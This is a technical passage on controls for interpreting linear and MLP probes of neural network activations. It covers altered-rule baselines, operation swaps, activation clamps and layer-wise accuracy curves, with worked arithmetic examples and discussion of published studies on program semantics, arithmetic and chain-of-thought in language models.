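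The same four products give the coordinates of $a - b$ when two of the signs are reversed. For 7 and 8, a linear probe can be trained to output either 5, the units digit of the sum, or 9, which is $7 - 8$ modulo 10. Both probes beat the baseline by the same amount, and their answers differ only because of the labels in their training data.

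## Asking the probe for a different rule on the same inputs

A probe that can finish an addition from partly processed digits can usually finish a subtraction just as well. In the altered-rule control, the researcher keeps the activations, replaces each label with the result of another rule on the same input, and trains a new probe. If the layer contains only the digits, the new probe should do about as well as the original. If the network has computed the sum, the original probe should do better, because it only has to read the result.

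Jin and Rinard (2023) introduced this control in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They suspected that their probe might be applying a rule to the raw input, a possibility that random labels cannot test.

### What the comparison can detect

Let the true label be the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 5, and the altered label the remainder of $a - b$. Dividing by 10 would link the two labels, because the sum and difference of two whole numbers are either both even or both odd, so the units digit of one rules out half of the possible units digits of the other. The remainders after division by 5 have no such connection.

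The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe after ordinary training on all 100 pairs of digits. All entries use a one-hot code, and chance accuracy is 20%.

| What the layer contains | Probe for $a + b$ | Probe for $a - b$ |
|---|---|---|
| The two digits | 20% | 20% |
| The digits and the remainder of the sum | 100% | 20% |
| The digits and both remainders | 100% | 100% |
| A separate entry for each of the 100 pairs | 100% | 100% |

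A gap appears only when the layer stores the sum and nothing that makes the difference equally easy to read. The gap disappears if the probe is an MLP with enough hidden units, because it can compute both remainders from the digits. The control then correctly shows no gap for a layer that holds only digits, but it also shows none when the network did compute the sum.

### Equally hard rules

The comparison is fair only if the altered rule is as easy for the probe as the true one. For one-hot digits, addition and subtraction meet this condition exactly. If the second digit $b$ is replaced with $10 - b$, with 0 left as it is, adding the new digit leaves the same remainder as subtracting the old one. For example, $7 - 8$ and $7 + 2$ both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The replacement only reorders the ten places of the one-hot code, which makes no difference to a probe.

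Other pairs of rules differ a great deal in how easily a probe learns them. Suppose that a layer holds only the digits and that the true label is the carry. A linear probe gets every carry right, but a linear probe trained in the ordinary way to predict whether the sum is odd is right only half the time. With oddness as the altered rule, the gap in accuracy would be 50 points, even though the network has not computed the carry at that layer.

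A carry in another base is a closer match. In base nine, a carry occurs when $a + b \ge 9$. On the same digits, this rule produces a carry for 55 of the 100 pairs, against 45 in base ten, so guessing the most common label is right 55% of the time under either rule. However, the rules disagree only about the ten pairs that add up to 9. Even on a layer that held only the base-ten carry, a probe for the base-nine carry would be right 90% of the time, so the gap in accuracy between the two probes could never exceed ten points.

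Difficulty also depends on how the layer stores the digits. Suppose the network adds the one-hot codes of the two digits, so that the layer records which digits occur but not their order. A linear probe can still compute every carry, but it cannot compute the borrow in $a - b$, because $7 - 8$ and $8 - 7$ produce identical activations and only $7 - 8$ needs a borrow. The probe gets one problem in each such pair wrong, so its accuracy on borrows is at most 55%. Accuracy is therefore at least 45 points higher on carries than on borrows, even though the network has not compared the sum with ten.

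In a follow-up, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, stated formally what makes an altered rule suitable. Let $\mathrm{acc}(M_0, M_1)$ be the expected accuracy when the network learned from data that follow rule $M_0$ and the probe predicts the results of rule $M_1$. If $M$ is the true rule, the altered rule $M'$ is a valid baseline when

$$\mathrm{acc}(M',M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M,M) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{acc}(M,M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M',M).$$

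In words, the altered rule must be at least as easy as the true one, both when the network and the probe learned the same rule and when they learned different ones. Now suppose that on the real network the probe scores higher for the true rule than for the altered one. The second condition then gives

$$\mathrm{acc}(M,M) > \mathrm{acc}(M,M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M',M).$$

The probe for the true rule therefore does better on the real network than it would on a network trained with the altered rule, so training on the true rule made the activations more useful to that probe. This does not mean that the network completed the calculation.

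The layer without digit order violates the second condition. A network trained to subtract would have to keep the digit order, and a probe on it could still compute every carry. $\mathrm{acc}(M',M)$ would therefore be 100%, while $\mathrm{acc}(M,M')$ is at most 55%.

A researcher would have to train a second network on the altered rule to check the conditions directly. The method is attractive because it avoids this extra training, so in practice researchers have to argue that the rules are equally hard. Jin and Rinard add that for some properties, such as a word's part of speech, there may be no alternative rule to use.

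### A language model trained on programs

Jin and Rinard worked with programs that control a robot on an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers. The programs are in a reduced version of Karel, a language for teaching programming, that has no loops or conditions and only five commands: move one square, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained on 500,000 random programs, each with six to ten commands for a robot on a grid. Before each program, the training text gave five pairs of grids, each pair showing the robot's world before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. Given five new pairs, the transformer wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

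The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting point, and whether it was facing an obstacle. Their input was the network's activation vector averaged over all layers, recorded while the network wrote a program. Jin and Rinard used the geometric mean of the three accuracies as a single score.

A probe could score well even if the activations hold only the grids and a list of the commands so far, because the probe itself might have learned to run the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard ran the same programs from the same starting grids but changed what the commands mean. They then trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the original activations.

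| Command | Flip meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Move | Turn left |
| Turn right | Turn left | Move |
| Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| Put down marker | Put down marker | Turn left |
| Pick up marker | Pick up marker | Turn right |

The new meanings all come from the original language, and the commands still take effect one after another. If the activations were only a record of the commands, a probe should therefore be able to learn either new version much as it learns the original. The next table gives the scores at the end of training for the state that the network's next command would produce.

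| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings scored highest with every probe, and also when the probes predicted states one or two commands earlier or later. In most cases the gap widened during the second half of training, as the network wrote more correct programs. Jin and Rinard concluded that the activations contain more than a record of the commands, and that a language model can learn what programs mean from predicting text alone.

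The control also exposed a false positive. About a fifth of the way through training, the network responded to every prompt with the same program, which consisted of nine commands to pick up a marker. Probes scored well then because they had only one program to learn. Probes for the flip meanings did about equally well, so the gap between the two scores was close to zero.

### Objections to the program experiment

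The adversarial meanings are harder to follow than the original ones. Originally, two of the five commands turn the robot and two affect only the markers, which the probes do not predict. Under the adversarial meanings, four commands turn the robot and the fifth moves it, so a probe has to keep track of every command. We would expect the adversarial probes to score lower even if the activations were only a record. Jin and Rinard observe that some sets of programs may be easier under some meanings than under others. Early in training, the adversarial probes often scored higher than the original ones.

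The flip meanings are a fairer comparison because they only exchange left and right, but the gap is then only 1.7 points for the largest probe. Jin and Rinard had a reason to expect this. The flipped path mirrors the original as long as no obstacle gets in the way, so a probe could read the true state and reflect it. The fairest altered rule therefore also gives results that are easy to derive from the true state.

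The prompt also gives an advantage to a probe for the original state, because it contains the final grids that the original meanings produced. Towards the end of a program, this probe can use the robot's final position and direction, which the prompt shows. This information helps a probe for the flipped state much less.

In an additional experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and gave the network the correct programs to read. For the state after the latest command, the linear probe scored 60.5 with the original meanings and 59.8 with the flipped ones. The probe with two hidden layers scored 82.5 and 82.4. Only the adversarial meanings still produced a clear gap, of 4.8 to 15.1 points.

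Jin and Rinard see these results as further support for their conclusion. They stress that flipping is a very demanding baseline, and that the small gap for the linear probe grew as the network improved. The prompts were also unlike anything in the training data, which may have disrupted the network's processing. Even so, the remaining large gaps all come from the rule that is harder to follow. When the prompt leaves out the final grids, there is little evidence that the network, rather than the probe, executed the programs.

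### Copied inputs at the end of a question

In a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Shalev Merin developed a different kind of altered-rule control and several related tests. They concern arithmetic word problems, where a model could in principle compute intermediate results before it writes anything. Researchers often look for these results at the last token of the prompt.

A copied digit can reach this token in Ouro-1.4B even when an ordinary probe cannot find it. Shalev Merin tested three more models in the same way. Shalev Merin made 137 sets of ten prompts from 77 word problems. The prompts in each set were minimal pairs, differing only in the last digit of one number. Subtracting the set's average activation vector from each prompt's vector removes what the ten prompts share and leaves the effect of the digit.

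In the three additional models, a linear probe on these minimal-pair differences read the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79–0.88 on held-out problems. A probe given one prompt at a time scored between 0.12 and 0.27, and training it on many more questions, up to 45,249, raised its best accuracy to 0.52. The probe on differences needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that a digit is present but cannot read it from a single new prompt.

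The copied token did not have to matter for the answer. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about the number of benches in a park, sometimes with a colour. In Ouro-1.4B, the probe on minimal pairs read the last digit of that number at 0.96–1.00 and the colour at 0.99–1.00. A probe's failure at the last token is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. If a probe for an intermediate result succeeds there, it may be computing the result from copied inputs.

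### The copy ceiling and the operation swap

Shalev Merin trains the same probe on one-hot codes of the digits to find out how much copies alone could explain. This probe's accuracy is the copy ceiling. As in conditional probing, the inputs serve as the baseline. A score above the ceiling shows that the network has combined the digits, but not that it has added them, since the products of circle coordinates described above would also produce such a score.

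The next test is an operation swap, which changes the rule in the question as well as in the labels. Each problem has two versions. In one, a friend gives a girl more stickers, so the first step is $a + b$. In the other, the friend takes stickers from her, and the first step is $a - b$. Let $D_+$ be the score for $a + b$ minus the score for $a - b$ on the addition problems, and $D_-$ the score for $a - b$ minus the score for $a + b$ on the subtraction problems. The test statistic is their average,

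$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}.$$

If the layer makes differences easier to read than sums by the same amount in both versions, that amount lowers $D_+$ and raises $D_-$, so it cancels out in $I$. The two rules therefore no longer have to be equally hard, as long as the gap in difficulty is the same in both versions. In the program experiment, the network saw only the original meanings, so a gap in difficulty could not cancel.

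### Why accuracy failed as a measure

At first, this test used probe accuracies as its scores. Shalev Merin tried it where the answer was known, in short solutions that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in the form "b = 5, a = 6". The model wrote $b$ correctly in 91% of cases. One token before writing $b$, it must have had most of what it needed to produce it, so the test should have detected the right operation.

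The digits were combined well beyond the copy ceiling, by 0.25, but the test failed because $I$ was only 0.017, below the required 0.05. An exploratory follow-up traced the failure to the random functions mentioned earlier, which linear probes read at this position as well as they read the sum and the difference. When probes can read every function of the digits almost perfectly, the true rule can't have noticeably higher accuracy than the others.

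Shalev Merin replaced accuracy with the share of variance that a label explains. The calculation first removes from the activations everything that copies of the digits can explain. It then averages what remains across all cases with the same label and measures how much of the remaining variance these averages explain.

A small example shows why this helps. Let $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 4, and let a layer have one entry for each of the 25 pairs, with a 1 for the pair that occurs. The layer also has five entries for the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 5, again in one-hot code. A linear probe reads the remainders of both the sum and the difference perfectly. Once we remove the contributions of the separate digits, the pair entries have a variance of 0.64 and the sum entries a variance of 0.8. Averaging over cases with the same sum keeps 0.16 in the pair entries and all of the variance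 in the sum entries. The same averaging for the difference keeps 0.16 in the pair entries and nothing in the sum entries. The shares are

$$\frac{0.16 + 0.8}{1.44} \approx 67\% \quad\text{for the sum}, \qquad \frac{0.16}{1.44} \approx 11\% \quad\text{for the difference.}$$

If the layer had only the pair entries, both labels would explain the same share, 0.16/0.64 or 25%.

The test also needs a threshold, because a mixture of the inputs could favour the required operation by accident. Shalev Merin generated 420 artificial data sets containing copies of the inputs and a general mixture of them, but no separate code for the required result. The mixtures included products of random codes, products of periodic digit features and the outputs of a random network. The largest value of $I/N$ in these data sets was 0.19, where $N$ is the average share of variance that the required result explains.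 Multiplying this value by 1.5 and rounding up gave a threshold of 0.30, and none of 420 new data sets passed the test.

In both Qwen2.5-7B ($I/N$ = 0.65) and Mistral-7B ($I/N$ = 0.48), the revised test succeeded one token before the model wrote a value. Shalev Merin had settled on the method before running these controls. However, Shalev Merin chose Mistral-7B after seeing the Qwen2.5-7B result, to replace a smaller Qwen model that had answered too few problems correctly to count.

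Three or more tokens before the model wrote the value, the result was unclear. The activations favoured the difference on both addition and subtraction problems. The model still usually went on to write the right value, so an unclear result is not evidence that a value is absent.

### Testing for use with a clamp

A probe cannot show that the network uses a value, so the last test is an intervention. Shalev Merin calls it a clamp. It takes the directions in which the activations differ from one value of the variable to another, and replaces only that part of the activation vector with the corresponding part from another problem. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, $h$ is the original vector and $h'$ the vector from the other problem, the edit is

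$$h \leftarrow h + UU^{\top}(h' - h).$$

If the network uses the value, the output should change to what the other problem's value implies. Shalev Merin compares the clamp with the same edit in random directions, which should do nothing, and with replacing the whole vector, which should have a large effect. A value counts as used if the share of pairs whose output changes is at least ten percentage points higher with the clamp than with the random edit, and the confidence interval for the difference is above zero.

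The clamp can give a misleading result if its directions also contain a copied digit, because replacing the copy can change the answer even when the network never uses an intermediate result at that position. In one experiment, an uncorrected clamp changed the value the model wrote in 30% of pairs. After Shalev Merin removed the copied digit's directions, the clamp changed the value in 2% of pairs.

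The most convincing check of the clamp uses geography. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer, the model has to identify the country, but it never writes the country's name. The test covered 1,038 cities in 25 countries.

At the last token of the city's name, replacing the country's directions made the model answer with the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, while replacing random directions never did. Replacing the whole vector did so in 85%. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the country as well as it could at the city's name, with 0.92–1.00 accuracy from layer 12 on. But neither replacement had any effect there in the layers tested, so the model did not use the country at that position.

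### An intermediate sum in Ouro-1.4B

Shalev Merin then applied the tests to Ouro-1.4B. In the addition version of the problems, the answer is $a + b - c$, and the model writes it without first writing $a + b$. Merin wanted to know whether $a + b$ appears in the activations just before the model writes the last digit of the answer.

On the addition problems, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variance and the difference 0.4%. On the subtraction problems, the difference explained 0.8% and the sum 0.1%. So $D_+$ is about 0.2 percentage points, $D_-$ about 0.7 and $I$ about 0.45. The published value of $I/N$ is 0.63, well above the threshold, so the activations follow the operation in the question. After Shalev Merin also removed the effects of carries and borrows, the ratio was still 0.57. However, the sum's lead on addition problems shrank to about 0.1 points, barely above zero.

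Even if the probe clearly passed, two explanations would remain. The activations may contain the intermediate sum $a + b$, or they may contain only the answer $a + b - c$ and a copy of $c$ in a combined form, since adding $c$ to the answer gives $a + b$. For the units digits, these are the same function of the inputs, so no choice of labels can distinguish them.

The clamp did not settle whether the model uses the sum. It changed the written digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for a clamp on the answer itself. The operation swap gave an unclear result before the model began to write its answer.

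### Sub-answers before a chain of thought

The second application concerned a published claim about chains of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave language models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They asked whether a model works out B, the sub-answer, while reading the problem or only while writing the steps.

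Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, on 10,000 problems each, and kept the arithmetic expressions in the test problems out of the training data. They counted a value as computed once a probe's accuracy exceeded 90%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe accuracy before the chain of thought was 50.5% for the sub-answer and 17.9% for the answer. During the chain, both rose to 97% or more. All nine models showed the same pattern. The researchers also edited the activations and found that the final answer depended on the chain but not on the first reading of the problem. They concluded that the models compute their answers while writing.

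The probing results alone support this conclusion only weakly. An accuracy of 50.5% could come from a sub-answer that is present but hard to read, or from a probe that works out the answer from copied digits in some of the problems. In a harder version, Kudo and colleagues included a variable the model did not need. Their best probe before the chain predicted this variable with 43.7% accuracy, not far below the 47.7% for a sub-answer the model did need.

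Shalev Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and got somewhat higher accuracies before the chain, 0.64 for the sub-answer and 0.32 for the answer. At the last token of the prompt, the same kind of probe read one of the copied digits with an accuracy of only 0.59, although minimal pairs showed that the digit was certainly there. A 90% threshold would have counted it as missing. The network had combined the digits beyond the copy ceiling, but the operation swap gave unclear results at both positions tested. Shalev Merin concluded that these tests cannot establish whether the model holds the sub-answer before it writes a chain.

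More definite evidence came from problems that the model answered without a chain. The problems "a = 2 + b, b = 2 + 1" and "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 2" both have the answer 5, but b is 3 in the first and 4 in the second. If the 4 from the second problem replaced the 3 in the first, the model would answer 2 + 4 = 6, which is the answer to neither problem.

Shalev Merin replaced the activations at all five tokens between the equation for the sub-answer and the token just before the answer, in every layer. The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the digit that differed between the two equations produced that answer in 88–90% of pairs. The model therefore does not carry the sub-answer forward by itself through these five tokens. It appears to return to the original digits shortly before it answers.

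Both problems in such a pair have the same answer, so the test could not detect a finished answer being passed to the output. In pairs with different answers, replacing the five tokens produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, more than zero but below the 10% that Shalev Merin had required in advance. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. For direct answers, the results agree with the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues about the sub-answer, but a weak early trace of the final answer remains possible. The results come from one model and one type of single-digit problem.

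### Several results at once, and results without a use

An altered-rule control can miss a computed value when the network also computes other functions of the input. A network might compute both $a + b$ and $a - b$ before it has processed which operation the question asks for. Probes for the two would then score equally, although the network computed both results itself. Comparing how much of the activations' variance each result accounts for helps only if the required result accounts for more.

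The opposite problem is a value that is present but has no effect on the output. Shalev Merin studied this in small transformers trained from scratch, where an independent search could find which position held the value the network used. The networks had to add or subtract two numbers, look up the result in a fixed table and add a third number, all modulo 23. The networks used the intermediate result held at a semicolon eight tokens before the answer.

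The clamp detected this use in all five networks, with gains of 0.60 to 0.98 over random directions, and found none in networks trained on a similar task that did not need the result. The operation swap passed at the semicolon and at every other position tested. At the filler tokens after the semicolon, a classifier could read the intermediate result with 0.63 to 1.00 accuracy, but editing it there did not change the answer. The swap had therefore detected a value that was present at those positions but that the network did not use.

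A negative result from the clamp can also be wrong, because removing the directions of the copied digits may also remove much of the code for the value. When Shalev Merin removed the copies of both operands in the small networks, only 26–44% of the value's directions remained. The clamp then detected the value in only three of the five networks. In one of the other two, it detected no use of the value, although the same clamp changed the answer in 97% of pairs without this removal.

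## Comparing probe accuracy across layers

Each check so far works on a single layer, but researchers often train the same kind of probe at every layer and plot its accuracy against depth. If accuracy starts low and then rises, they usually conclude that the network computes the variable at the layers where it rises.

A probe that computes the variable on its own needs only the raw input, so its accuracy should be high from the first layer that contains the input, then stay flat or fall as later layers make the input harder to read. If the network computes the variable, accuracy should rise at some later layer. This rise should be clearest with a weak probe, because a strong one could already compute the variable from earlier layers.

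Later layers cannot add information about the variable when all token positions are taken together, but a probe usually sees only one position, and attention can bring new information there at any layer. Accuracy can therefore rise simply because the input has reached that position.

### Arrival and computation

Suppose we probe the "=" in problems such as "7 + 8 =". Layer 1 copies the second digit to this position, layer 2 copies the first digit, and layer 3 computes the carry and stores it there. The table gives probe accuracies after ordinary training on all 100 pairs of one-hot digits. The probes are linear except in the last column.

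| Contents at "=" | First digit | Second digit | Carry | Units digit of the sum | Units digit, MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: the "=" sign | 10% | 10% | 55% | 10% | 10% |
| Layer 1: second digit | 10% | 100% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Layer 2: both digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Layer 3: both digits and the carry | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Probe accuracy for the carry rises at layers 1 and 2, where attention only copies digits, and is flat at layer 3, where the network computes the carry. Accuracy reaches 100% as soon as both digits are present because a linear probe can add them itself.

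To tell whether a probe's accuracy rises because information about the operands has arrived or because the network has computed something from them, we can plot probes for the operands beside the probe for the variable and look for a rise after the operand curves have levelled off. In the table, only the linear probe for the units digit shows such a rise. It occurs at layer 3, where the network has computed the carry but not the units digit. As in conditional probing, the rise shows that the network has done a nonlinear step, but not which variable it computed.

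Operand probes can also show that the digits were not copied to "=". In "7 + 8 =", attention at the 8 can already bring in the 7, so the network could compute the carry there and move only the carry to "=". If even strong probes cannot find the digits at "=", a carry probe that succeeds there is probably not adding them.

In real networks the curves rise gradually, and they are hard to compare because identifying a carry takes less precision than identifying a digit. Suppose a layer stores each digit's value with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A probe that picks the nearest digit is right about 44% of the time, while a probe that adds the two noisy values and compares the total with 9.5 gets the carry right about 90% of the time. On a plot, the carry would therefore seem to appear before the digits. It is fairer to train the operand probes to predict the digits' values,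 then use their errors to calculate how accurately a probe could derive the carry.

Probe accuracy can also rise in a later layer because that layer stores the digits differently. If each digit is a point on a circle, linear probes can identify both digits but cannot get every carry right. For example, a probe that scores each digit by how far its point lies towards 7 and away from 2 gets the carry right for 80 of the 100 digit pairs. If a later layer also stores the digits' values along a line, accuracy rises to 100%, even though the network still has not added the digits.

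### Copying in trained networks

Such copying appears to happen in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. It reads a table of solved examples and a new row, then predicts the new row's missing value at a separate answer token. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave it tables that follow the rule $z = a \cdot b + c$ and trained probes on the answer token alone. From about layer 5, the probes recovered the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ with a very high $R^2$. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the early layers copy the inputs to the answer token.

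The product $a \cdot b$ became readable there at the same layer, and so did the final answer in a similar experiment. The curves at this token therefore provide no evidence that the network collects the inputs, then multiplies, then adds.

Copies of the inputs could account for much of this. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the best linear prediction of the product is $(a+b)/2 - 1/4$, which has an $R^2$ of 6/7, or 0.86. The best linear prediction of $z$ has an $R^2$ of 18/19, or 0.95. If the inputs range from −1 to 1 instead, a linear probe on the copies explains none of the product's variance. A high $R^2$ for the product is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of the inputs.

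Gupta and colleagues also probed the activations of all of a data point's tokens together. These include the input tokens, so the inputs do not have to arrive from other tokens. The $R^2$ for the product rose sharply at layer 6 and fell towards the end. The rise is better evidence that the network makes the product easier to read. They interpret it as a sign that TabPFN follows the order of operations, but probes at the answer token could already read the answer at layer 5.

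In another experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the table followed the rule $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, and an extra column selected one of many pairs of coefficients. Probes given every token except the one for this column recovered the coefficients, and their accuracy rose sharply at layer 6. When each pair of coefficients had its own table, the probes failed even on their training data. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the successful probes identified each pair by some signature instead of reading the coefficients. If so, the rise may mark the layer where information from the extra column reached the other tokens.

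Language models move operands in a similar way. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) converted the final position's activations after each attention module into token predictions. Each operand was the top prediction in 45–49% of the problems, though usually only one of the two appeared in a given problem. *All for One* (2025) blocked the last token of a three-number problem from attending to the earlier tokens, one layer at a time, and found that layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B were critical for moving the numbers.

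*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used operand probes to test whether probes for the correct answer were doing the arithmetic themselves. At layer 5, MLP probes read the operands almost perfectly, both as whole numbers and as digits, but probes for the correct answer were highly accurate only in deeper layers. The researchers concluded that the answer probes refine partial information about the answer that the network has already produced.

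This result makes it unlikely that the probes added the operands in the form they have at layer 5. But a deeper layer might store the operands in a form that is easier to add. The argument also depends on the variable, because a probe that cannot learn to compute a whole sum from a few thousand examples may still learn to compute the carry.

### Carries and digits in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct

The layers that *All for One* identified fall within the range where Yan's carry curves rise in the related model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Yan trained linear probes at the last token of the prompt in each of the 32 layers. Accuracy for the carries out of the units, tens and hundreds places began to rise steadily around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19. Yan takes accuracy near 100% as a sign that the model has formed a clear and stable representation. Yan reports no probes for the operands, and the carry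 curves could look the same if layers 15 and 16 copied the numbers to the last token and the probes did the addition.

The table lists the variables in the study and whether a linear probe could derive them from one-hot digits.

| Variable | Derivable by a linear probe? | Where accuracy becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger, or whether they are equal | Yes | Layers 10–14 |
| Carry out of each place | Yes | Layer 19 |
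| The sum, within a range such as 500–509 | Yes, with very precise weights | Layer 19 |
| Hundreds digit of a three-digit sum | Yes | After about layer 28 |
| Tens and units digits of the sum | No | After about layer 28 |

Yan describes the first variable as the structure of the formula. The probe has to distinguish problems of the forms $a + b$, $b + a$ and $a + a$, where $a$ is greater than $b$. A linear probe can do this just by comparing the two numbers. If $d$ is the first number minus the second, the probe can give the three forms the scores $d - 0.5$, $-d - 0.5$ and 0.

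A linear probe can derive the hundreds digit by comparing the sum with 100, 200 and so on. This works because the sum never passes 999, so the hundreds digit never returns to 0 as the sum grows. The tens and units digits do return to 0, so a linear probe cannot predict them from separate digits without error.

To compute the exact sum from the digits, a probe must weight the hundreds digits a hundred times as heavily as the units digits and still distinguish 503 from 504. Yan trained the probes for only ten epochs, which may not be enough to find such weights. High accuracy on the sum is therefore somewhat better evidence that the probe is reading the variable than high accuracy on a carry is.

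A probe that distinguishes 503 from 504 at layer 19 has in effect found the units digit of the sum, yet the accuracy of the digit probes levelled off about nine layers later. Some of the delay may be due to the smaller training set, since Yan used 4,000 problems for each range of sums but only 1,000 for the digits.

The probe for the form of a two-digit problem peaked around layer 10, so the last token must contain some information about the two numbers by then, rather than receiving all of it at layers 15 and 16. This information could be a rough copy of their sizes, or the result of a comparison the model made at an earlier position. Operand probes at layer 10 could help tell these possibilities apart.

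Yan's best evidence that a probe reads a result is that a probe trained on the hundreds digit of sums also predicted the hundreds digit of products and differences. Yan reports peak accuracies of more than 0.8 for multiplication and 0.6–0.7 for subtraction, but elsewhere puts both close to 0.9. A probe that had learned to add copied operands would still output a digit of $a + b$ when the prompt contained $a \times b$, so it would usually be wrong. The test shows that the model represents the result of the required operation, at least at the layers where the probe transfers well. It does not explain how the earlier carry probes succeed.

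The carry curves peak around layers 18 to 20 and then dip. Yan suggests that the model's focus shifts, or that new information partly obscures the carry. The curves would also dip if the probe computed the carry by adding copied digits and those copies became harder to read.

### When the input fades with depth

Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that the loss of information about the input from layer to layer can distort comparisons between layers. They probed both recurrent layers of ELMo for parts of speech, along with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The table gives accuracies in per cent and selectivity in percentage points. The control accuracies were calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy.

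| Network and probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained, MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2, MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, as earlier studies also found, but they are clearly more selective on layer 2. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech falls by 0.6 points, while its accuracy on the control task falls by 6.0. Selectivity therefore rises by 5.4 points, entirely because the probe learns fewer random tags.

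Individual words are harder to recognise in layer 2 than in layer 1 because layer 2 is further from the word vectors. Knowing which word it is looking at helps a probe predict the part of speech, so a probe on layer 1 may be more accurate only because it can recognise more words.

A linear probe is only 0.3 points more accurate on layer 2 than on the untrained network, and an MLP probe is slightly less accurate. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on layer 2 must still use something the network has learned about parts of speech, because they can rely less on word identity there. This is plausible, but a linear probe still learns 65.2% of the random tags in layer 2, so it can recognise many words there too.

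They describe layer 2 as consistently more selective across all their probes, but their results contain one exception. When a simple probe predicted which word each word depends on, selectivity fell slightly at layer 2, from 6.7 to 6.2 points.

For a carry, selectivity may change in the opposite direction. As described above, with random labels for pairs of digits, it can fall from about 32 points to 0 when a later layer mixes digits that an earlier layer stored separately. A selectivity curve largely shows how easily the probe can recognise the inputs, and recognising them can become harder or easier with depth.

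### Later digits in small addition networks

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) report a case where a probe's accuracy rises and then disappears. They trained four-layer transformers with about 3.4 million parameters to add two numbers whose sum was at most 999. They reversed the digits of every number, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The networks could therefore write each digit of the sum without first computing the digits that came after it in the output.

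Baeumel and colleagues trained networks that treated either each digit or each whole number as a token. They varied this separately for the input and the output, which gave four kinds of network. They predicted that a network would compute only what it needed for its next output token. At "=", a network that writes digit by digit should therefore represent only the units digit, while a network that writes whole numbers should represent all three digits of the sum.

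To test this, they trained linear probes and MLP probes with 64 hidden units at "=", using 5,000 problems, 80% of them for training. They also used circular probes. For each kind of network, they chose the five best checkpoints. The table gives these checkpoints' average accuracy on test problems and the linear probe results.

| Input | Output | Correct answers | Digits of the sum that linear probes could read at "=" |
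|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three by the last layer |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three by the last layer |

These results follow the output format, as predicted. MLP probes mostly gave the same results, except in networks that read whole numbers and wrote digits. In those networks, MLP probes predicted the tens and hundreds digits above chance at layers 1 and 2 (numbered from 0 to 3) but not at layer 3, while linear probes stayed near chance at every layer. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the MLP probes were partly solving the task themselves.

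The input format makes this plausible. When each digit is a separate token, attention can copy only the units digits to "=". When 347 is one token, copying anything from its position may copy all three digits, and a probe can then use digits the network does not need yet. This would explain why the exception did not occur in the networks that read and wrote digits as separate tokens.

Baeumel and colleagues give two weaker reasons. One is that the effect does not persist to layer 3. But if the probe was adding copied digits, it should still succeed there unless the digits had become harder to read, so the effect could have disappeared because either the copied digits or a value that the network computed had faded.

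Training might also lead a network to compute a later digit and then discard it. When the network writes the tens digit, attention in layer 3 can read the vector at "=" as it stood after layer 2, so training can reward preparing the tens digit there. No later position reads the layer 3 output at "=", which is used only to write the units digit. A network that prepared later digits this way could produce the observed pattern, with probe accuracy above chance at layers 1 and 2 and at chance at layer 3. Baeumel and colleagues argue that training gives no reward at "=" for representing later digits, but they do not consider this route.

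Their other reason is that the weaker linear probes failed. For the tens digit, this fits their explanation, since a linear probe cannot properly derive it from separate digits. But the linear probes could also have failed because the network had computed the tens digit and stored it in a nonlinear form. Baeumel and colleagues themselves suggest nonlinear storage to explain a similar gap between MLP and linear probes in networks that read and write whole numbers.

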